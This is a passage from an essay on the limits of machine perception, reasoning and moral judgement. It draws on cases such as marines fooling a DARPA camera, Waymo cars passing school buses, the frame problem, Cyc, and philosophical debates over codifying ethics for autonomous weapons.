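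Robots can take a similar shortcut. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests controllers that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The controllers still performed well on their usual simulated tasks without any instruction, because the scene alone indicated the task. Given a different instruction in a familiar scene, they tended to carry out the old task. A kitchen robot with this habit might clear the table when asked to lay it. Removing the objects associated with the old task raised the share of trials in which the robot followed the new instruction from 39.0% to 64.4%.

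### The marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, describes a test with American marines in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account by Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad. To collect training data, its engineers had marines walk about in front of the camera for six days. On the seventh day, they invited the marines to try to touch the camera without being detected.

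All eight succeeded, as the military news site Task & Purpose reports in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling so loudly that Root could hear them. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The engineers had in effect defined a person as something that looks like these marines walking, and that definition no longer fit when the marines changed how they moved and looked. The test supports only limited conclusions. Six days of walking is a tiny training set, Root's account includes no control group or error rates, and Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what such systems could do by 2023. Engineers could certainly add somersaults and boxes to the training data.

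But the marines would then have tried something else. Scharre argues that armies face opponents who adapt. A system that sorts photographs of household objects meets unusual cases only as they happen to occur, whereas a guard system meets them as fast as its opponents can invent them. A human sentry who had never seen this trick would probably not have recognised a person either, because only the box was visible. But he would have known that cardboard boxes do not giggle or cross fields by themselves.

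### Driverless cars and school buses

Texas has a very clear rule that drivers must stop and wait while a school bus shows its stop signals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had far more data than DARPA's engineers did, and its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo autonomous vehicle came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

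The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December, attributes the car's behaviour to a software change rather than a failure to recognise a school bus. Waymo's software included a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August Waymo released a new version with a different method of predicting what other road users were about to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on to make room, because the software treated the car as being in the bus's way.

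In those cases the software identified the bus correctly but misjudged what it was doing. "Stop for school buses" and "don't get in the way of buses" are both sensible requirements, and they conflict only if the bus is waiting to leave. A driver who knows that children are getting off does not wonder whether the bus is waiting for her to move. Waymo did not state in the report whether the faulty predictions came from training or from written rules, so the case is not evidence that learned systems in particular fail in this way. But the feature for giving way to buses had existed before August without causing this problem, which shows that an update can disrupt behaviour that previously worked.

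Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of twelve citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the update. By the end of January 2026, there had been 23 incidents in Austin since the start of the school year and nine in Atlanta since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another in Austin on 25 March. NHTSA later opened a second inquiry, this time into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

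One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then prompted a human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), has not yet determined the probable cause.

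The car had done what seemed best for the kitchen robot, which was to recognise a doubtful case and ask. It had also stopped while it waited. A person made the mistake, and human drivers in five other vehicles also wrongly passed the bus that morning.

### Machines that see better than people

Defenders of machine vision can fairly say that those five drivers had common sense and passed the bus anyway, and that machines make fewer mistakes than people on many tasks. In 2015 a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, slightly below the 5.1% that researchers had measured for a human.

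The human figure came from one person, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of his errors came from confusing similar breeds and species or from forgetting that a category existed. The comparison measured how often each side chose the right name from a fixed list, for photographs from the same collection that the network had trained on. Every mistake counted the same, so confusing two breeds of dog was as bad as confusing a turtle with a rifle. The result is useful if the machine will do a similar job, such as sorting products on a conveyor belt. It is a poor guide to how either side will handle pictures from outside the collection, where the people in *CounterCount* lost 1.4 points and the models lost 42.

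Comparisons on the road are closer to actual use. In January 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In the same statement, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he noted that Austin's schools had previously recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Waymo's cars had two dozen, but there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each met a stopped bus, and Peña gave only a national figure for Waymo, of thousands of encounters a week.

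He may well be right. After a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, the company said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. It also said that, according to its own model, an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14. A machine that never looks away has an advantage in such an emergency, even if it fails to understand some things about buses.

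But an average over ordinary traffic covers people who are mostly trying not to cause accidents. Unlike the children in Austin, an enemy would study a machine's software for weaknesses, and could choose what its camera saw, as the marines did. The number of miles driven or pictures labelled doesn't measure how a machine performs against someone looking for the case its makers left out.

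## Reasoning: knowing what matters in a situation

A machine that has recognised everything in front of it still has to work out what its actions will do and which results matter. Waymo's software correctly identified the school bus but wrongly inferred what the bus was waiting for. For decades, many researchers in artificial intelligence hoped to prevent such mistakes by writing everyday knowledge as sentences of logic, from which a program could deduce what to do.

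### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 two of these researchers, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, tried to prove from written facts that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up his number and dialling it. The proof failed because nothing they had written ruled out the caller's telephone vanishing while he read the phone book. They had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called this difficulty the frame problem.

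The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. A program has the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position.

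The number of these statements grows quickly. If a household robot can perform 100 actions and 200 facts about the house can change, there are 100 × 200 = 20,000 pairs of an action and a fact. Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so nearly every pair needs its own statement, and each new action may require 200 more. In *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, Soutchanski (2025) puts the worst case at twice as many, or 40,000 here, because he counts separate statements for true facts that stay true and false facts that stay false.

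People seem to manage with one general assumption, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic cannot express this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A program that concludes an object will keep its color when moved has to withdraw that conclusion on learning that someone moved it into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore invented logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but some early versions gave absurd results. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described what is now called the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The man should die, but the logic equally allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man lived. Each story contained one exception to the assumption that things stay the same, so the logic gave no reason to prefer the first.

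Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a neater method, which he published in 1991. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, the programmer lists, for each fact, everything that can change it. For a plate on a table, the rule would be that the plate is on the table after an action if and only if the action put it there, or it was there already and the action did not remove it. In general, for a fact *F* and an action *a*:

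*F* after *a* ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (*F* before *a* ∧ ¬γ⁻)

Here γ⁺ means that *a* is one of the actions that make *F* true, and γ⁻ means that *a* is one of the actions that make *F* false. Opening a door is in neither group, so the plate stays where it is, and no one has to write a statement about doors and plates. The household robot needs 200 of these "successor-state axioms", one for each fact, and 100 more axioms to state when each action is possible. Apart from some extra statements about names, these 300 axioms replace the 20,000 or 40,000.

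Reiter had proposed another solution in 1980, but for years other researchers neither tested nor trusted it. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it later became the basis of important applications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved", so citing that problem today as proof that machines cannot reason about their actions is out of date.

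These solutions depend on what the programmer has listed. Soutchanski points out that Reiter's method in its basic form handles only simple actions with definite results, performed one at a time, and that the programmer must write out any indirect effects. If the list of ways to remove a plate omits pulling away the tablecloth, a robot that pulls the cloth will deduce that the plate is still on the table. The deduction is valid, but it covers only what somebody put into the model, like the proofs that Smith criticised.

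### Conditions that nobody lists

Turning the key starts the car if there is fuel in the tank and charge in the battery, and if nobody has disconnected a cable, stolen the engine or pushed a potato up the exhaust pipe. However long the list becomes, someone can think of another condition. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. His example is a rowboat, which will get you across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, they fit each other, and so on.

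McCarthy imagines giving a man a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The man suggests walking upstream to a bridge. When he hears there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he is shown the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. He is infuriating, but the wording of the puzzle doesn't rule out any of these things.

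McCarthy proposed a rule called circumscription. In a puzzle about crossing a river by boat, a program using this rule assumes that nothing could stop the boat from working except things whose existence follows from the facts it has. If those facts don't imply a leak, the program plans to use the boat, and it withdraws the plan if it later learns of one. McCarthy thought that people constantly jump to conclusions in this way and that intelligent programs must do so too. But he also said that the conclusion is right only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. You can rely on that in a puzzle, but he wrote that on a real river bank you would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis.

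Circumscription is a sensible policy for someone in a rowing boat, who can turn back if the boat leaks, but it would be a poor policy for launching missiles. A program that had no facts about the moon would have mistaken the moon's radar echoes at Thule for an attack.

Reiter's method also leaves this problem to the programmer. Soutchanski advises ignoring the "minor" qualifications and assuming that the axioms state all the preconditions. That works well when the programmer knows which qualifications are minor. A potato in the tailpipe is minor for an ordinary driver but may not be for someone guarding a politician's car.

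### Dennett's robots

A robot with every fact it needed would still have to find the important ones in time. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 sees that the battery is on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but has not deduced that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

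Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. So the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to label implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the door doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and then the bomb goes off.

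This is a parable, and no competent engineer would build R2D1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most programs of this type use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates the facts that an action directly concerns and leaves the rest alone. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard records the cup's new position and leaves its record of the room's temperature unchanged. This is fast, but it can reproduce R1's mistake. If there is a spoon in the cup, the robot's records will still place the spoon in the cupboard.

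Even with a rule that whatever is inside a moving object moves with it, the robot would still have to work out which other beliefs to check. That depends on what it is doing. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, and that there is now a bare patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. In the earlier kitchen example, the guest's napkin mattered to clearing the table only because it was a sign that she was coming back. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking, argued that no category of fact can safely be excluded in advance, because almost any fact might bear on a decision.

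Faster computers do not remove this difficulty. A search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but someone first has to think to search for both.

McDermott replied that people overlook things too. A novice chess player has all the information needed to see that a move will lose the queen, and plays it anyway. A robot can therefore stop considering things at some reasonable point, as people do. Fodor answered that this does not explain how to choose that point. He is right, but an engineer may not need an explanation. If a robot's shortcuts caused no more harm than a person's, its owner could reasonably use it without a theory of relevance. McDermott's reply therefore weakens the claim that the problem makes useful robots impossible. It does not help someone decide whether to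 trust a particular robot, because that depends on what its shortcuts leave out.

Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that the philosophers' objections are only superficially related to the technical problem whose name they borrowed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a difficulty with logical notation as evidence against thinking machines in general, but the robot still has to notice the bomb, whatever that problem is called.

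Dennett didn't think the problem counted against artificial intelligence in particular. He described making a midnight snack, which he could do only because he knew, among countless other things, that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer leaves the bottle when he pours it into a glass. People use this knowledge without noticing, so philosophers had overlooked it. Programmers discovered it because a computer starts with none. Since people can make sandwiches, some physical process must find the relevant knowledge quickly. Dennett didn't claim to know what that process was, but he thought it preposterous that the brain stored each fact as a separate sentence.

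### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later books that researchers had misunderstood what people know, and that everyday skill does not rest on stored facts and rules. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, whereas an experienced driver does so when the engine sounds and feels right, and may not notice doing it. According to Dreyfus, rules help beginners, but experts stop using them. In what he called "skilled coping", experts see a situation as already calling for a certain response, without first collecting neutral facts and working out which ones matter.

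Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described an experiment on this in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own, although the sums should have left him little time to analyse the game. The experiment tested only one man, but the result fits the common experience that experts act well without deliberating.

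Dreyfus also argued that the approach would fail because it led to an endless regress. If relevance depends on context, a program needs rules for recognising which context it is in. Those rules must refer to certain features of the situation, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the program needs further rules to recognise.

Defenders of written rules answered that the regress may stop. A machine that only loads dishwashers need not work out that its context is dirty dishes, because its owner settled that by buying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the rejoinder that the successes of this kind of artificial intelligence came in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers knew beforehand which facts could matter. Both sides can accept these examples, which suggest that the regress is a serious obstacle only when nobody can fix the context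 in advance.

Dennett replies that people are aware of only the surface of their own thinking, so an expert who notices no reasoning may still be doing some. If someone had told Dennett that the turkey was poisoned, he would not have made the sandwich, so some process in him was ready to use that information. Kaplan's chess could also have relied on such a process. The sums show that he did not need much conscious analysis, but they cannot show what his brain was doing instead. Dennett's reply also does not establish that the process consists of applying rules to sentences.

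In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks started building machines that reacted directly to their sensors, without a central store of facts. Dreyfus partly approved, but he thought these robots avoided the frame problem rather than solving it, because they responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and could not register a change in what those features meant. He had more hope for the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who held that experience shapes stable patterns of brain activity, each preparing the animal to respond in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Dreyfus never explained how people work out what is relevant when an unfamiliar situation requires them to step back and think.

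His criticism is stronger than his alternative. It gives good reason to doubt that a list of facts and rules could capture everyday skill. But Freeman's account describes a physical mechanism, which someone might one day copy, so the criticism does not rule out machines with that skill.

### Cyc

The most direct way to answer Dreyfus was to try writing the knowledge down. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, began doing so in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to overcome the narrowness of expert systems. He liked to point out that a medical program might diagnose a rusty old car with measles. His project, Cyc, took its name from "encyclopedia", but was meant to contain what encyclopedias leave out because their writers assume every reader knows it. Lenat planned to spend about ten years writing this knowledge by hand, and expected that Cyc would then have enough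 of it to learn more by reading.

His staff took ordinary texts and asked what a reader had to know already to understand them. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened will assume that Wellington was alive and had heard the news. The staff wrote this kind of knowledge in a formal language based on logic, and an inference program combined the statements to answer questions. They also divided the statements into contexts, so that "vampires do not exist" could hold in general and "Dracula is a vampire" could hold in the novel. This kept contradictions under control, but the program then had to find the right context for each question, which is where Dreyfus expected trouble.

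In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms. By 2017 the total was about 24.5 million. In one demonstration, a user searched captioned photographs for a happy person, and Cyc found a man watching his daughter learn to walk. The caption did not mention happiness, but Cyc had statements to the effect that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, later sold the system for specialised uses, such as helping medical researchers search patient records.

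It is hard to tell whether Cyc has common sense. Davis and Marcus, who asked about the polyester salad, pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. They could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with everyday reasoning. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* contrasts the huge resources that went into the project with its "rather unimpressive results", and quotes a description of it as one of the most controversial endeavours in the history of artificial intelligence.

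Lenat disagreed that the project had failed. In 2023, the year he died, he and Gary Marcus wrote that Cyc could carry out long chains of reasoning quickly enough to be useful and could show its steps. But they concluded that a trustworthy general system would have to combine knowledge like Cyc's with language models, which learn a good deal of common sense from their training text.

Cyc is weaker evidence that specifying common sense is impossible than its critics sometimes suggest. The project may have disappointed because of its choice of notation, or because a few dozen people could not write fast enough. But like the kitchen robot's owner, Cyc's staff could not tell how much was missing, even with 24.5 million statements. The plan also assumed that writing statements by hand would become unnecessary after about a decade, but the staff were still adding them thirty years later.

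### One rule about drinks cans

Missing knowledge also affects even very simple moral rules. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs points out that researchers who tried to give robots ethics usually assumed that the robot already knew the morally important facts, for instance that a soldier was surrendering. To show what this assumption leaves out, he imagines a robot in a room with several coloured towers of drinks cans. Its only rule is that it is wrong to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The robot knows who owns each tower, and the red one belongs to someone who is away.

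The operator tells the robot to knock down the red tower, and it refuses. He then positions it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives into the cans because nobody has told it that driving into a tower destroys it. The designers can easily add that knowledge, but the robot could also destroy the red tower when it is hidden behind another one, or by making a neighbouring tower fall on it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, the designers must foresee far more side effects. Even if they managed to include them all, the robot might, like R1D1, be too busy making deductions to act. Briggs notes that nobody would want a weapon to spend an enemy attack calculating the millions of ways its own operators might be misusing it.

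The operator can also lie. He says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot believes him and knocks it down. The designers teach the next version to trust its sensors over what people tell it. This time the operator says that the absent owner has given him the tower, which no sensor can check, and the robot knocks it down again. The designers then make the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after he has given a forbidden order. That stops the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who mixed up the towers, because it won't believe her explanation.

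To treat these two people differently, the robot has to judge whether the operator knows the rule, realises that going straight will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to do it. Briggs suggests that the robot could say it will hit the red tower if it goes straight, and wait for a reply. An honest operator would apologise, but a dishonest one could also apologise and then try something else, so the robot would also have to decide whether to believe the answers.

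A person might fall for the story about the gift too, and Briggs ran no comparison with human attendants. But most people who had refused a direct order, and then noticed the operator lining them up with the same tower, would treat the sequence of orders as evidence about him and become suspicious of anything he said next. A programmer can write a rule for that sequence once someone has thought of it, as with the tablecloth and the potato. Briggs adds that in peacekeeping and counter-insurgency, soldiers need to infer people's intentions to tell fighters from civilians, and those people have stronger reasons to deceive than his operator does.

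Briggs mentions two safeguards that Arkin proposed for armed robots. One lets a human operator override the robot's ethical software after identifying himself, so that others can review the decision later. The other is a counter, which Arkin calls guilt, that rises whenever the robot learns it has acted wrongly and makes the robot more cautious from then on. The override would keep a robot from being paralysed by its own deductions, but it gives the final decision to the person who, in Briggs's example, is trying to cheat. The counter works only after the robot has acted wrongly and found out.

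Briggs believes that engineers can in principle solve these problems, though the solutions may be far off. The record of hand-written knowledge fits his view better than Thompson's "not ever". Dreyfus's regress does not prove impossibility, because an incomplete, finite set of rules might still handle situations as well as people do. But "infeasible in practice" has solid support where designers cannot fix in advance which facts may matter. Forty years of work on Cyc produced no published evidence that hand-written knowledge can cope with such situations. Planners in the 1980s who wanted an expert system to decide on launching missiles would have needed that evidence.

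## Moral judgement: whether it can be written as rules

Briggs's robot had a clear moral rule but too little information about how towers fall. Suppose engineers could give a machine all the facts about its surroundings and the effects of each action it could take. They would still have to tell it how to choose among those actions. Lawyers have long written instructions for situations they cannot foresee, and they have a standard example of how hard this is.

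### No vehicles in the park

In a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a park. The rule clearly applies to a family car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart said that general words like "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, and he called this feature of rules "open texture". A judge ruling on the toy car has to decide whether it is enough like a family car in the ways that matter to the rule's purpose, because the wording doesn't settle the question.

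Hart gave two reasons why legislators cannot remove such doubts in advance. The first, which Thompson also gave, is that they don't know every combination of circumstances that will arise. The second is that they haven't fully decided what they want. A council that banned cars to keep the park peaceful may never have asked itself how much peace it would give up to let children play with toy cars. A programmer who asked the council for its complete wishes would get no answer on this point, because the council hasn't decided yet.

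Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, replied to Hart in the same year that purpose matters in the core as well. He imagined veterans who want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. A machine that recognised trucks perfectly would exclude the memorial unless it could also take the rule's purpose into account. Even if the rule does forbid the memorial and the council should make an exception, somebody has to judge which exceptions to make.

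Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), using a rule with no vague words. A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The numbers up to 1,000 fit "add 2 as far as 1,000 and 4 after that" just as well as they fit "add 2". The teacher can give him another rule for interpreting the first, but the pupil may misunderstand that one too. Wittgenstein concluded that a rule alone does not determine how to apply it. At some point people stop interpreting and go on in the way their training and shared habits make natural.

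A computer adds 2 to 1,000 and gets 1,002 without interpreting anything. Its circuits determine what it will do next, but not whether that is what the programmer meant. A machine that learns from examples is more like the pupil, since any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. But nearly all people write 1,002, even though they also learn from finite sets of examples.

### What a good person knows

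In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell used Wittgenstein's example of the pupil to argue that nobody can codify what a virtuous person knows. A kind person, for example, can tell when a grieving friend wants company and when he wants to be left alone. McDowell predicted that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong" (quoted on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions).

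McDowell argues that people can have a consistent moral view without being able to state its principles. Even in arithmetic, he says, no formula guarantees that someone will continue a series correctly, and nobody thinks less of arithmetic for that. His argument removes one reason to believe that a moral code must exist, but it does not prove that there is none. His prediction about hard cases rests on experience, as does Smith's doubt that anyone could finish the contract for a refrigerator.

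Jonathan Dancy explained more specifically why moral rules fail in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and later work. A woman who borrows a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to him. If she finds out that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks she no longer has any reason to return it to him, not even a weak one. The same feature can also count in favour of one act and against another. People's enjoyment of an event is usually a reason to hold it, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public execution is a reason not to hold one. Dancy's view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles is called particularism.

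It creates an immediate problem for a simple kind of decision program, which gives each feature a fixed number of points and chooses the action with the highest total:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and *w* is the feature's weight. If Dancy is right, no fixed weight for pleasure will work, because the weight must be positive for a concert and negative for an execution. The programmer could instead list a verdict for every combination of features. With 30 features, the list would have 2<sup>30</sup> entries, more than a billion, which is too many to write by hand but still finite. Dancy's examples therefore count heavily against short lists of weighted duties, but much less against the possibility of a code.

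### An argument against any future machine

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this literature to argue against autonomous weapons. Better engineering could answer most existing objections, such as complaints about poor targeting, so they looked for one that would apply to every future machine. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out their first argument like this:

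1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

To apply this to war, they add a requirement from just war theory, the ethics of when and how people may fight. Those who fight must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

For the second premise, they cite McDowell and Dancy, but also philosophers who believe in moral rules. John Stuart Mill wrote that no one can write rules of conduct that need no exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, people can only study the situation until they form a considered opinion about which duty matters more. So one can accept that rules need judgement without accepting Dancy's particularism. But Mill and Ross show only that people use judgement when they apply rules, not that this judgement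 follows no pattern.

Purves and colleagues say less to defend the first premise. They assume that programmers must give a computer explicit instructions, and cite Dreyfus's view that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. They leave open what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness, for instance, or practical wisdom, but they think a programmed computer could have neither.

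They accept that they may be wrong about both premises. If they are right, the premises hold for all future machines, so the conclusion would be permanent, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Principles and patterns

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend moral principles in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept for the sake of argument that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, but point out that a principle can include the conditions under which this happens. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" is still a general principle, and it gives the right answer about the execution. They also argue that people could not acquire practical wisdom if the considerations that can matter were too many or varied for a human mind to grasp.

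This is a good reply to Dancy, because his examples show only that simple principles fail. It is less useful to a programmer, because McKeever and Ridge do not claim to have the full list of principles, which they treat as something for moral thinkers to work towards. A machine would also have to recognise whether a crowd was taking pleasure in suffering, which might be hard at a boxing match.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that right acts must share some pattern that people can learn. People learn words such as "right" and "unfair" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and often agree. If right acts had nothing in common apart from being right, those examples would be no more help in judging new cases than past lottery draws are in predicting the next one.

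A particularist can reply that the pattern may be visible only to someone with human reactions. People with a sense of humour can see that funny remarks have something in common, but someone without one might not find it by studying the words. That is plausible, but the pattern still exists, and people learn it from examples. The argument therefore makes it hard to believe that moral judgement has no learnable structure.

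But people can sometimes learn a pattern that they cannot write down, as Polanyi's example of faces shows. So "codifiable" can mean two things in the argument of Purves and colleagues. It might mean that someone could write a finite procedure of any kind that gives the right answers. A trained neural network is a finite procedure, even if it consists of billions of numbers that no one can read as principles, so a network that judged as well as a good person would make the second premise false. Alternatively, "codifiable" might mean that people could state the principles. Then the second premise may well be true, but the first is doubtful, since a network does not need stated principles. The argument cannot rule out a network that judges as well as a good person in either sense. That would require separate evidence that no amount of training could produce one.

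### Law as a machine

*Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) argues that law and morality already work much like automata. Legislators make rules, judges interpret them and police officers enforce them, and none of these people has to master all of morality. A robot would only have to do one of these jobs at least as well as the fallible person who does it now. Its designers could take their time writing the rules and have others check them for bias, and the robot would then apply them without getting tired or angry. MacIntosh argues that if the point of the rule of law is to have impartial rules govern people, lawyers should want to automate as much of the law as they can.

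He realises that this picture of law may be too mechanical. In what he calls the "deliberation" conception, lawyers argue about how to interpret ambiguous rules, and they improvise more than they follow rules. But he thinks a machine could imitate even this well enough. It would randomly pick one of the interpretations that the parties to a case offer, then search earlier decisions for statements that support it. If it found none, it would try another. The law often allows more than one defensible verdict, so people reading the judgment might not notice anything odd. Another of his machines sets sentences according to a human interviewer's rating of the offender's remorse, from one to ten.

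In both examples, people do the difficult part before the machine starts. The lawyers worked out which interpretations were worth putting forward, and the interviewer judged whether the offender was sorry. MacIntosh's "WebGeneral" would also rely on human judgement, asking platoon leaders about the risk to civilians and the importance of a target before authorising or refusing a mission. He admits that machines struggle to recognise objects on the ground, and concludes that a robot general would be easier to build than a robot soldier. The random judge might also imprison one person and free another in an identical case, and avoiding such arbitrary treatment was one of the reasons for automating the law.

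MacIntosh also concedes a good deal to McDowell. He says that knowing the law includes knowing when to break it, and he doubts that a further law can always settle when to do so. His best point is that a machine such as a parking enforcement robot does not need the wisdom of a good person, so our inability to codify that wisdom is no objection to the robot.

A weapon also needs less judgement if it holds fire whenever its rules do not clearly permit an attack. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (Howard, 2023) describes such a design by Arkin. Operators could enter the coordinates of hospitals as places where the weapon must not fire. Howard thinks that a drone built this way would not, on its own, have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in 2015. The design has this advantage without codifying morality, because it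 needs only the hospital's location.

Such rules are less helpful when they clearly permit an attack that a good person would not make. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a fascist. No one drafting rules for a weapon would have thought to mention the trousers, and a rule that did would not capture why they mattered to Orwell.

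### Machines that acquire habits

Howard agrees that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, but he rejects the assumption that machines need morality written as rules. He and some colleagues want to add a second layer to machines like Arkin's, made of neural networks that learn moral habits from experience, much as children do. This approach comes from virtue ethics, the tradition McDowell also belongs to, which starts from good character instead of rules.

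Arkin objects that a network cannot explain its decisions and that its operators cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and that when they justify a moral choice they are usually rationalising it afterwards. Howard's answer underestimates how much people know about one another. An officer has some idea of what a tired or frightened soldier may do because he has been tired and frightened himself, but that experience does not help him predict errors such as a network misclassifying a turtle as a rifle.

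Some object that people disagree about which morality to teach robots. Howard replies that variety among robots could be as valuable as variety among people. A care robot in Saudi Arabia might learn different habits about touching patients from one in Europe. He thinks the laws of war, which both Saudi Arabia and the United States accept, provide enough agreement for weapons. The two countries may agree on the wording, but as with Hart's example of vehicles, the wording of a treaty can leave unclear which cases it covers.

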